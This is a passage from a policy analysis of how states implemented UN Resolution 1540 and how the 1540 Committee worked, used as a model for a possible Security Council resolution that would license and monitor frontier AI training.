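States passed bans more readily than controls because a ban takes a few lines in a penal code, while a control needs inspectors, forms and a budget. Treaties explain much of the remaining variation. Bans are most common for chemical weapons, where the Chemical Weapons Convention already required them, and IAEA safeguards agreements led states to adopt more measures for nuclear material. Biological materials have no comparable inspectorate, and states had taken barely a quarter of the possible measures to secure them. AI has neither a treaty nor an inspectorate, so its starting point would be closer to that of biological materials.

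Even the bans were far from complete. In 2016, only 116 of 193 states specifically prohibited private possession of a biological weapon, and 103 had measures to enforce the prohibition. Only 41 had a ban covering the means of delivering nuclear weapons, because neither the nuclear treaties nor the terrorism conventions require one.

Regional differences were larger still. Western states had 90 per cent of the possible border and export controls, compared with 18 per cent for African states. The gap was much smaller for bans, with Western states at 89 per cent and African states at 48 per cent. After 2011, the states that had done least by then improved by about 12 percentage points on average, while those that had done most improved by about 4.

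The Committee completed its third comprehensive review in 2022. It had reduced the number of boxes in the matrix template in 2017, so later percentages are hard to compare with those of 2016. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) reported steady progress but still called full implementation "a long-term task", much as the Council had in 2006.

### Staff, money and unanswered requests

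Security Council Report (2010) found that a lack of capacity was delaying implementation in many states. A small foreign ministry may have one official to deal with several weapons treaties, the terrorism resolutions and the supplier groups' lists. The Stimson Center points out that the Group of Experts cannot tell such a state what to do first, because it has no mandate to give that advice and all the duties formally have equal weight. Governments therefore tend to do what they already care about or what a donor will support. A survey of national contact points, the officials who deal with the Committee, reached 105 countries and received 34 replies. Many respondents were unsure of their role.

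Some governments also see little reason to act. The Committee found that the less a region used nuclear energy, the fewer measures its members had for nuclear materials. One UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. During the 2016 review, some Council members worried about burdening small countries that posed no risk, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016). The concern is reasonable for rules on guarding reactors but less so for trade controls, because a smuggler can use a port in a country with no weapons industry. Khan used Dubai this way, and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, did not pass an export control law until 2007.

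The Council relied on voluntary assistance to help states with weak capacity, and the Committee matched states that needed help with states and organisations that offered it. By April 2016, 56 states had asked for assistance. Of the 47 states registered as donors, 8 had responded to another state's request. The Committee recorded 51 positive responses over five years, but most did not address what the country had asked for. A third only mentioned projects already under way or offered help if someone else paid for it.

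The states requesting assistance were partly at fault, because many requests were too vague for a donor to assess and few states used the form the Committee had designed in 2007. But donors had also paid only $7.6 million into the UN trust fund used for this work, or about $39,000 for each UN member, and most of it went on meetings and visits. In a background paper for the review, the 1540 Committee (2016) suggested a dedicated fund for countries that were willing to comply but not a priority for donors. In December 2016, the Council called for more assistance, including voluntary contributions, the United Nations reported.

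Requests for assistance then declined. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2022) counted six in 2020 and four in 2021, and in 2022 no state submitted a new request that needed matching. The pandemic may explain some of the decline, and states may also have decided that asking was not worth the effort.

Direct contact seems to have worked better. In April 2016 the Committee and the African Union brought 12 African states together with possible donors in Addis Ababa, the first meeting of its kind. Africa's share of measures rose by 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2016, when the Committee was paying the continent more attention. Outside the UN, the Stimson Center organised volunteer lawyers and students to draft model trade laws for Caribbean countries. The Committee also found that states attending more of its events had more measures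 in place, but this is weak evidence that the events helped. Of the 27 states that attended more than twenty events, 22 were offering assistance to others, so they were probably well ahead before they attended.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The Committee's figures cover laws and penalties but not court cases, so they don't show whether states have used the laws to prosecute anyone. The aftermath of the Khan affair gives some indirect evidence. Courts convicted members of his network in South Africa in 2007, Germany in 2008 and Switzerland in 2012, using laws that predated Resolution 1540. Malaysia had no such law and could only detain Tahir and then release him. A statute evidently makes prosecution possible, which supports the Council's decision to require one, although South Africa's did not stop the network from operating there.

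It is just as hard to credit the resolution with seizures of nuclear material. Georgian officers caught smugglers with highly enriched uranium in Tbilisi in 2006 and 2010, but they had made a larger seizure at a border crossing in June 2003, ten months before the Council adopted the resolution. Detection equipment, foreign intelligence and undercover police work probably mattered more than how the law worded the offence.

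The resolution failed most clearly with Islamic State, which used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria while it controlled territory, money and people with technical skills. No national law could reach the group, and a duty to legislate works only if the government can enforce its law where the offender lives. Most frontier developers have offices, bank accounts and employees in countries with working courts, which makes them much easier to regulate than Islamic State, or even Khan's suppliers.

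Prosecutors may not need a special law in every case. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained advanced NVIDIA chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. Fraud law applies when somebody lies, but it would not cover a developer who openly trained a dangerous model in a country that did not forbid it.

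### Illustrative clauses for an AI resolution

The first three paragraphs of an AI resolution might read as follows:

> 1. *Decides* that States shall give no support to any private person or company that trains, obtains or transfers a controlled model without a licence from the State where it operates;
>
> 2. *Decides also* that every State shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit any private person or company from training a controlled model without such a licence, stealing a controlled model's weights, knowingly receiving stolen weights, or assisting or financing any of these acts;
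>
> 3. *Decides also* that every State in which a company trains a controlled model or runs a large computing facility shall:
>
> (a) register the facility and require its operator to identify any customer who rents enough computing to train a controlled model;
>
> (b) decide on a licence before training begins, and require tests for dangerous abilities before the developer uses the model internally or releases it;
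>
> (c) require everyone who holds the weights to protect them and to report thefts and serious accidents;
>
> (d) control the export and first publication of the weights;
>
> (e) give a national authority the staff and powers to inspect, and set penalties larger than the profit from a violation.

A footnote would define a controlled model as one trained with more than a set amount of compute, counting the compute used to train any larger model whose answers it learned from. A committee would set that limit and the size at which a facility counts as large, and could change both. The clauses avoid the term "non-state actor" and the licensing problem it brings, but they would still need a starting date, perhaps a year after adoption, to give parliaments time to act.

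Paragraph 2 would apply everywhere, so a developer could not escape the ban by moving to another country, while the heavier duties in paragraph 3 would apply to a state only once it had a developer or a large facility. This would answer part of the Philippines' complaint about equal obligations. The 1540 Committee already marks some boxes "not applicable" for states that have declared in a binding instrument that they have no relevant materials or facilities.

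### Two states under these clauses

In a country with several frontier developers, paragraph 1 would stop the government from funding or hiring an unlicensed company. Paragraph 2 would need a short act, which the companies would probably try to weaken. Paragraph 3(b) would be the hardest to carry out, because the authority would have to assess models as competently as their developers do while competing with them for staff.

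The government could afford this but might not want to pay for it if it feared that strict licensing would help a rival country. The requirement for "appropriate effective laws" would let it create an office that approved every application within a day, and a committee that counted statutes would still give it an X. A better matrix would record how many models the authority had tested, how many licences it had refused or changed, and how many qualified people it employed. Governments would object to publishing some of this, but they would find it much harder to satisfy this matrix just by passing laws.

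A small country's only connection to frontier AI might be a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips, which foreign companies rent. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could perform about 7 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day, so one customer renting all of them would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about fifteen days. A regulator told a month after the project began would be too late, so the operator would have to report large customers before giving them access.

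Paragraph 1 could unexpectedly affect this country, because governments often attract data centres with tax breaks and cheap electricity, which might count as support if a customer trained a model without a licence. Paragraph 2 would be easy to carry out, since the parliament could copy a model law. Paragraph 3(a) would need only a few officials, because the data centre operator already knows who pays for the chips. Guarding the weights would also matter, since the servers would hold a copy throughout training.

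The country could not test the model, however. It might accept results from the developer's home government, but would then depend on that government being strict. A customer could also do half of the training abroad and stay under the limit in both countries unless each asked for the total. The 1540 assistance system would fill these gaps poorly, because the country might wait years for an answer to a request for help. A shared testing body with its own budget would be more reliable, and the Council would have to arrange for it when it adopted the resolution.

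If states treated these clauses as they treated Resolution 1540, the small country would probably pass the ban within a few years and postpone the controls. Pressure from a major trading partner might speed it up, as it did in Malaysia. But the partner would care most about its own concerns, such as keeping chips from a rival, and might not mind who rented the data centre for other purposes.

### Existing AI laws

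None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to get a licence before training a model. If the Council kept the words "appropriate effective" in a resolution on AI, all of these governments could still claim that their existing laws meet much of the requirement.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to paragraph 3. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply mainly when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they are weaker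 for a model a company keeps for itself. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as Resolution 1540 does not ban governments' own projects.

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and the European Commission supervises the largest models. A member state with a data centre but no developer, such as Malta, therefore does not need its own team of testers. Countries in other regions could pool their regulators in the same way, though few regions have a common body with the power to fine companies.

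California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within fifteen days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer chooses its own tests and does not need permission to train a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

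These laws would meet parts of clause (c), but an AI resolution would bind the whole United States, and a developer can train its models in a state that has no such law. The laws are also vulnerable to a task force that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would do more than either state law. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers could still start training without a licence.

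China has no general AI statute. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, and they address political content at least as much as physical danger. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks but set few specific duties for developers. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would partly meet clause (d), though they exempt published technology.

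## National reports and the Committee that reviews them

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report on how they carry out Resolution 1540, but many had last reported more than fifteen years earlier. The Committee cannot inspect a country or rule that it has broken the resolution, and any one of the Committee's fifteen members can delay its work. An AI committee set up the same way would learn about dangerous models late, and mostly from governments with a reason to appear diligent.

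### From national report to matrix

The Council asked for first reports by 28 October 2004. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, each government decides on the format and contents. It can write a narrative, fill in the Committee's matrix template or combine the two. The report should cover paragraphs 1 to 3 of the resolution and, where appropriate, the weaker paragraphs, such as those on control lists and trafficking.

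The Group of Experts then updates the country's matrix. The 1540 Committee approves the matrix only once the government has agreed to the contents, and publishes it on the website only with the government's consent. A government therefore supplies most of the evidence about itself and negotiates the result.

Reporting and review can take years. Bhutan submitted its first report on 19 August 2009, almost five years after the deadline, and an addition on 19 March 2013 (1540 Committee, 2020). The Committee approved a matrix for Bhutan on 9 December 2020, more than seven years after the government had last written. There may have been earlier versions of the matrix, and the experts may have found newer laws themselves.

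The Committee seems to spend little time on individual countries. It held its 110th formal meeting on 21 November 2025, an average of about five a year. Its summaries of meetings since May 2020 mention requests for assistance, training for national officials, letters to states that have not reported, the Committee's website and the choice of experts, but no debate about any one country's laws. The members discuss the matrices mainly as a set, during the comprehensive reviews.

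The Committee was also slow to start. In December 2004, more than a month after the first reports were due, its chair told the Security Council that the Committee had spent its first six months becoming operational and had not yet begun to consider the reports.

### No inspections, verdicts or deadlines

The 1540 Committee has no inspectors, and nobody from it checks whether, for example, a licensing office described in a national report has any staff. The IAEA, by comparison, can send inspectors to a nuclear plant to compare the operator's records with the material on site. The Committee's members and experts visit a country only at the government's invitation. In the year to November 2025 they visited four countries, to help prepare or review plans for carrying out the resolution.

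The Committee does not rule on compliance either, and the marks in the matrix should not be read as rulings. A blank, for instance, may mean that the country has no law or that the experts do not know of one.

States also have no deadline for updating their reports. In later resolutions the Council again called on states that had never reported to do so, and encouraged the others to send more information "when appropriate or upon request of the 1540 Committee". A state that repealed its export control law could therefore leave its old report unchanged without missing a deadline.

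This mild procedure has some advantages. Many governments resented the Council making law for them in 2004, and they might have sent fewer reports to a body that graded them. A state that expects help is also more likely to admit that it has no biosecurity law than one that expects a reprimand. But the procedure leaves the Committee knowing little about whether states enforce the laws it records.

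### What the figures measure

First reports came in over more than twenty years:

| Date | States that had reported | States that had not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 129 | 62 |
| End of 2008 | 161 | 31 |
| End of 2015 | 176 | 17 |
| November 2025 | 185 | 8 |

By April 2006 the 1540 Committee (2006) had also asked the states that had replied for more detail, and 79 had provided it. First reports then came in more slowly, and only nine states sent one in the decade after 2015. The Committee last wrote in September 2025 to the eight states that had still not reported, and offered to help.

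Most of the reports are old. In its 2015 review, the 1540 Committee found that 77 per cent of the reports it had received dated from 2004 to 2008, and that 76 states had sent the rest. The other 100 of the 176 states that had reported by then had sent nothing for at least seven years. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) gives the total number of states that had reported, 185, but not the number that had recently updated their information.

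Enforcement can therefore be weak even when nearly every state has submitted a first report. A two-page letter from 2004 counts the same as a detailed account of inspections and court cases, and a report counts whether it promises a law or describes one already passed. In 2016, about nine in ten states had reported, but the average state had taken just under half of the measures in the matrix.

By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point for the experts to write to, though the earlier survey suggests that many would not answer. Of the twenty states that updated their details in 2025, only one was naming a contact for the first time.

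Action plans are more informative, because a government has to set out what it will do next. The chair's November 2025 statement lists 48 plans from 39 states, a fifth of the UN's members, as some states had submitted more than one. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025), a widely available summary of a Council meeting that August, overstates the number of states with plans as 48.

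UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes a workshop in San José in April 2026 where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on Costa Rica's plan for implementing the resolution. Germany paid for the workshop. The participants turned the government's priorities into specific measures. Bringing them together is useful because customs, health and police officials may each know only part of what the resolution requires. But such plans are voluntary, and they record what a government intends to do.

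### How one objection stops the work

The Committee acts by consensus. Its members approve proposals from the Group of Experts through a no-objection procedure, so any one member can block a proposal by objecting. In effect, this gives all fifteen members a veto, which only the five permanent members have in the Council itself.

Every January the Committee is due to send the Council a programme of work for the year. The members discussed a draft for 2025 on 2 December 2024 and then held no formal meeting until 17 June 2025, probably because the Council did not agree on who would chair its committees until 29 May. In August the chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Council that the Committee was still working on the programme. By 1 October the members were discussing one for 2026 and 2027, so they apparently never adopted one for 2025.

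At the August meeting, the American delegate said China had blocked consensus by promoting a false account of how export controls affect ordinary trade, and that it was misleading developing countries. China's delegate rejected this in a second statement. He had earlier called for fair and non-discriminatory export controls, and for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Pakistan similarly complained that supplier groups behave as exclusive clubs, and again proposed a UN working group, open to all states, to deal with refused exports.

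China's complaint has some merit, as Malaysia's permit rule for American AI chips shows. But blocking a programme of meetings and training courses was a poor remedy, because such a programme does not restrict anyone's trade.

The second dispute concerns the experts' travel. Britain complained in August 2025 of "unwarranted objections from some Committee members" that had kept the experts away from outreach events, where they explain the resolution to officials. The United States named Russia, which it said objected particularly to events that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive topics, such as synthetic pathogens and investigations of chemical weapons use. It said Russia had also recently objected to an expert attending a forum on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention.

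Russia replied that the resolution already places serious obligations on national authorities, and that nobody should use it as a pretext for interfering in countries' internal affairs. It argued that the Committee has no role in control or oversight, and that other members are artificially adding topics such as terrorism, sanctions, digital development and information security. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the underlying disagreement is that the United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants them to work under the Committee's strict direction.

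Russia is right that the Council never gave the Committee the power to judge states, but an expert who explains the resolution at a conference is not judging any state. Resolution 2663, which Russia voted for in 2022, also directs the Committee to take note of advances in science and technology, so it is hard to argue that talks on synthetic pathogens are outside the mandate. The Committee still took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, so Russia's objections did not stop all such work. They seem to have affected which subjects the experts could discuss and with whom, and the subjects on Russia's list are close to AI.

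Staffing is a third difficulty. The Group of Experts should have nine members, but in March 2026 it had six, which meant about 32 countries per expert instead of about 21. The Committee was still considering candidates for the other three posts and had been discussing vacancies on and off since at least April 2023. The Secretary-General did appoint a new coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, in January 2026.

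### A year without a chair

In 2026 the Committee had a programme of work but no chair, the reverse of the year before. The vacancy came from how the Council fills committee chairs and had nothing to do with Resolution 1540. Council members share out the chairs of all the committees as a single package, mostly among the ten elected members, and the five permanent members have to approve it.

The United States objected first, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It did not want Colombia to chair the committee on Haiti, apparently because of tension between President Trump and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up its claim in December 2025, but a dispute over the committee on Iran sanctions then prevented agreement.

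The Council had suspended its sanctions on Iran under a 2015 nuclear agreement, which included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. France, Britain and the United States consider the 2025 use of this procedure valid, and say that the Iran committee therefore exists again. Russia and China consider it invalid, and say that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. They will not accept an allocation that includes the Iran committee, and the Western members have insisted on including it.

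To get around this, Colombia proposed in the spring of 2026 that the Iran committee meet and appoint its own chair, and that the Council then publish a list of all the other chairs. The three Western permanent members accepted, although they had strongly opposed treating the Iran committee separately. Russia and China were apparently uncomfortable with this because it would have required a committee they do not recognise to meet.

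On 19 August 2026 the ten elected members and the five countries due to join the Council in January jointly protested against the delay, calling it the longest in the Council's history (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies*, 2026). *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, who thinks Russia, with China's implicit support, is retaliating for the return of the sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions that he said no longer fitted conditions in Iran.

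Neither side had given way by mid-September. Massoud (2026) reported on a further attempt to get the committee working in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal for UN experts to monitor the sanctions (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The delay could also affect 2027, because the incoming members cannot easily divide up the chairs without knowing which are free.

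In the meantime, each month's Council president has stood in for the missing chairs. Presidents have mostly limited themselves to urgent tasks, partly because they already have a Council to run. Some members also apparently believe that if the committees worked normally, there would be less pressure to reach an agreement. A president can skip a task its government dislikes. In May, China chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, and Colombia circulated it after taking over in June.

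The 1540 Committee coped better than some other committees. Britain, which is traditionally its vice-chair and was Council president in February, proposed a programme of work running to January 2027, and nobody objected. The United States gave the annual briefing on 16 March. But a president who serves for a month has little time to learn the subject, and has less reason than a chair to follow up on unanswered letters or vacant expert posts.

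### The review due by December 2027

In December 2025 the Committee agreed on a procedure for the comprehensive review that Resolution 2663 requires. By March 2026 the experts had begun updating the matrices, and the Committee had asked states to submit new information by the end of May.

The timetable for the current review is tight. For the last review, the Committee briefed the UN's regional groups in February 2020, discussed the updated figures in June 2021, held open consultations from 31 May to 2 June 2022 and finished later that year. The pandemic caused some of the delay. The current review started in early 2026 and would end in the second half of 2028 if it took as long. The Committee has begun it with no chair and fewer experts than it should have.

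In its review, the Committee could still improve on the published figures by reporting how many states sent new information in 2026 and how many matrices rest on documents more than five years old. It could also revise the matrix template, which dates from 2017. In August 2025 South Korea's delegate suggested that the Committee consider whether the template takes enough account of new technology, and the members discussed it at several meetings that year.

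The Committee could take a modest step towards covering AI by adding a box for controls on AI models that can help people make biological or chemical weapons. The box would impose no new duty, but governments with such controls would have somewhere to record them, and others might ask why their own box was blank. A single objection could stop even this. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government hopes that the review will produce clear recommendations for strengthening the resolution, but Russia's position on new topics makes it doubtful that they would cover AI.

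### What an AI committee would need

The experts on Resolution 1540 mainly compare national laws with a list of required measures, but an AI committee would need technical staff who could judge whether testers had tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and whether the security around its weights would stop a skilled thief. They would have fewer countries to study closely, though, because few have a frontier developer or a very large data centre. Twenty or thirty specialists could probably follow those countries, with a smaller group to help other states pass the basic ban.

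The staff would also need information from companies, and the existing Committee has no power to demand any. In March 2026 a manager from DHL, the delivery company, voluntarily met the Committee's experts and explained DHL's general methods for checking shipments and customers against sanctions lists. An AI committee would need unpublished test results, the amount of compute used in training and reports of thefts. Some of this information could help a rival company or show a terrorist what a model can do.

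No developer would willingly give such material to a committee of fifteen governments that always includes the United States and China and gains five new members every year. The technical staff would therefore have to hold it under secrecy rules and give committee members only the staff's conclusions. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it restricts what inspectors may disclose about the factories they visit. For the most sensitive material, the staff could examine files on the developer's premises without taking copies. The staff should also be able to hear from employees and outside researchers, because a government may not know, or may not want to report, that its leading company has skipped a test.

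States would have to report within weeks, because the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of thousands in the five years between comprehensive reviews. Under an AI resolution, the Council could "decide" that states must report, instead of calling upon them to do so, and tie the deadlines to events. A government might have 30 days to report a new licence and a week to report stolen weights or a failed safety test. These deadlines are realistic, because the California and New York laws also give developers only days to report an incident.

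These deadlines would achieve little if one member could leave the staff without a chair, a programme or permission to travel. The Council could write default rules into the resolution so that last year's programme continues until the members agree on a new one, and staff may accept an invitation unless nine members object. It could also let chairs stay on for as long as their country remains on the Council, as Security Council Report has suggested for all the committees. Panama chaired the 1540 Committee in 2025 and was still on the Council in 2026, so under that rule the Committee would have had a chair all year.

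## Penalties, incentives and states that do not comply

A state that ignores Resolution 1540 faces no automatic penalty. The Security Council would have to adopt a further decision to punish it, and the Council appears never to have punished a state for failing to pass or enforce the required laws. The lack of automatic penalties would matter little for AI at first, because a few countries hold most of the computing power, but as training costs fall, more countries would be able to develop dangerous models each year. Governments could pressure lax states by grading them publicly, restricting trade with them or sending inspectors under a treaty. Grading and trade restrictions work best on small states, and powerful states would find it hardest to accept the draft treaty that most exposes them to inspection.

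### What happens to a state that ignores Resolution 1540

According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, Germany explained during the April 2004 debate that no government could enforce the resolution against another on its own, and that any measures would need a specific decision by the whole Council under paragraph 11. This protected weak states from a powerful one that might use the resolution as a pretext for acting against them. It also meant that any permanent member could veto measures against itself or an ally.

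The 1540 Committee has no enforcement powers either. In 2005, an American task force asked what standards the Committee would use to evaluate states and how hard it would press them to comply. Richard Cupitt, one of the Committee's experts from 2005 to 2012, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Nearly at the Brink* that by 2012 the answers were "none" and "very little". The Committee was also short of money. Its direct budget in 2011 was about $3.1 million, enough for about thirty thorough assessments of a country's export controls, which could cost more than $100,000 each.

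The Arms Control Association (2014) points out that governments cannot openly disregard a Chapter VII decision, but without clear criteria they can do the easier parts and leave out the rest. Governments that do not even report can expect little more than another letter offering help.

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but for their governments' own weapons of mass destruction programmes. It came closest to enforcing the rules of Resolution 1540 in Syria. In September 2013, a month after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Council adopted Resolution 2118, which recalls Resolution 1540 and orders the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. Al-Bab's *Syria* (2013), which reproduces the text, notes that the Council agreed to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that the resolution did not allow coercion.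 He added that it also required other countries, especially Syria's neighbours, to report attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical weapons, according to the United Nations.

The Security Council had threatened to penalize the Syrian government if it used chemical weapons. UN investigators later found that government forces had used chlorine as a weapon, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions. A state that had merely failed to pass an export control law would have much less to fear.

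Cupitt sees an advantage in not coercing states, because many passed laws anyway, which he takes as a sign that they accept the resolution as legitimate. But progress has been slow. The Stimson Center (2024) reports that states had taken 56 per cent of the measures in the matrix by the 2022 review, an increase of about 6 per cent since 2016. At that pace, states would need more than forty years to take the rest.

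### How much universal compliance matters for AI

Frontier training is concentrated in very few countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total. The sample covered only part of the world's capacity, and developers have since begun very large projects in the Gulf and elsewhere, so the shares have probably changed. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

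An AI resolution would cover almost all frontier training if the United States, China and a dozen other host countries enforced it strictly, even if the other 180 or so UN members did nothing. Nuclear smuggling is different, because Khan could use a port in a country with no nuclear industry. Skilled people are also scarce. In a 2025 interview cited in *If Anyone Builds It*, David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A country that welcomed an unlicensed developer would need to attract some of them.

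A developer with 150 staff could easily move to a country with lax rules, but it would not have to. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for a Chinese company that had rented about 300 servers there with advanced NVIDIA chips, which American export controls kept it from buying at home. If each server held eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the servers could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days and 10²⁵ in four months. The engineers could then take the finished model home. A developer avoiding a licence could do the same, or could publish an open-weight model from a lax country and make it available everywhere.

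Falling costs would also increase the number of countries where this was possible. Suppose again that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that better methods cut this sixfold each year, and that a developer wants to finish training in 100 days. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the developer would need:

| Years from now | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | $900 million |
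| 1 | 4,900 | $150 million |
| 2 | 810 | $25 million |
| 3 | 135 | $4 million |

A project with 29,000 chips needs a large data centre, which few countries have, but one with 135 chips needs only about seventeen servers, which a company could install in almost any capital city. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) likewise expected people in many states to gain access to AI capable of harming society. By the third year the leading developers would have much stronger models, and their home countries would still matter most for the newest dangers. But if the older capability was expert help with a pathogen, it would be just as deadly as it was three years earlier.

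A government can penalise some developers that move abroad. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* interprets the resolution as requiring states to criminalise possession of weapons materials wherever the offender is. This reading is possible because paragraph 2 refers to "any non-State actor" without mentioning territory, but many states apply most of their criminal law only at home. An AI resolution could remove this ambiguity by requiring each state to apply its ban to its own citizens and companies abroad, including their subsidiaries. This would deter a company with American investors and customers, since it would have a lot to lose at home, but would do little to deter a small group that had moved all its assets abroad.

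The strictest controls are needed first in the thirty or so countries with specialised data centres. An AI resolution could give other countries perhaps two or three more years, but by then governments would need a way to put pressure on those that still had not complied.

### Public grades and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has been more effective than the 1540 Committee at pressing governments to change their laws, although it has no legal power over them. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and its 40 recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them, as FATF members or through regional bodies.

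To assess a country, officials from other governments study its laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks, and publish a detailed report. They give one set of grades for the laws and another for results, such as whether prosecutors win convictions. The 1540 matrix has no equivalent of the grades for results. States can ask for peer reviews of how they carry out Resolution 1540, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017. According to the Stimson Center, these reviews are less common than those in narrower fields such as nuclear security.

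A country with poor grades normally has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Governments tell their banks to take extra care with blacklisted countries. The FATF does not ask for extra care with grey-listed countries, but many banks take it anyway because regulators have fined banks heavily for handling dirty money.

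Grey-listing seems to be expensive for the listed country. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimate that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues, who examined international payment records in 2016, found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. These results are hard to compare because one study measures investment and the other counts payments. Listed countries also often have other economic problems, so the effect of listing itself is hard to isolate.

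The effect on laws is clearer. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime as the FATF requires, and she attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. While Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, it passed a series of new laws, and in 2020 its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. Earlier governments had repeatedly detained and released him.

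The FATF probably also explains why controls on financing illicit trade spread much faster than most of Resolution 1540's other controls between 2011 and 2016, since finance was the part of the resolution that an outside body graded.

Better money laundering laws have not clearly reduced crime. Ronald Pol, a money laundering policy researcher, estimated in 2020 that the whole anti-money-laundering system takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money. An AI regulator could likewise be rated highly for its procedures while dangerous models went unnoticed, so assessors would need to examine the tests done on models.

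The system has also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. In December 2020 Turkey, under pressure from the FATF, passed a law whose title refers to preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but most of its articles dealt with other matters. The law let the interior minister suspend charity and association officials facing terrorism charges. In 2021 Amnesty International accused the government of using the FATF's assessment as an excuse to target civil society. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey that October. Banks have also closed the accounts of customers in poor countries because the checks cost more than the business was worth. In 2015 the Californian bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia stopped handling them, though many Somali families depended on the money.

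In 2021 the FATF acknowledged both kinds of harm and began revising its guidance. If countries were graded on AI controls, cloud companies might similarly refuse all customers from a country with a poor grade, including its hospitals and universities.

Powerful states also get bad grades, but they face smaller consequences. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to find out who really owns American companies, but did not put it on a list. Congress passed a law to address this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by the end of 2025 Ukraine had failed to get Russia blacklisted, partly because members decide by consensus.

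A body that grades countries on AI could start with those whose data centres exceed a set size, instead of visiting all 193. The FATF made a similar choice in 2024, when it decided to concentrate its monitoring on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. Thirty assessments at $100,000 each would cost $3 million, about what the 1540 Committee spent in 2011, though testing AI models would add substantially to that.

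The banks would be harder to replace. NVIDIA loses a sale if it avoids a country with a bad grade, and it risks no fine for selling there unless export controls already forbid the sale. The governments of chip-exporting countries would therefore have to attach a consequence to the list, such as requiring a separate licence for every large shipment to a listed country.

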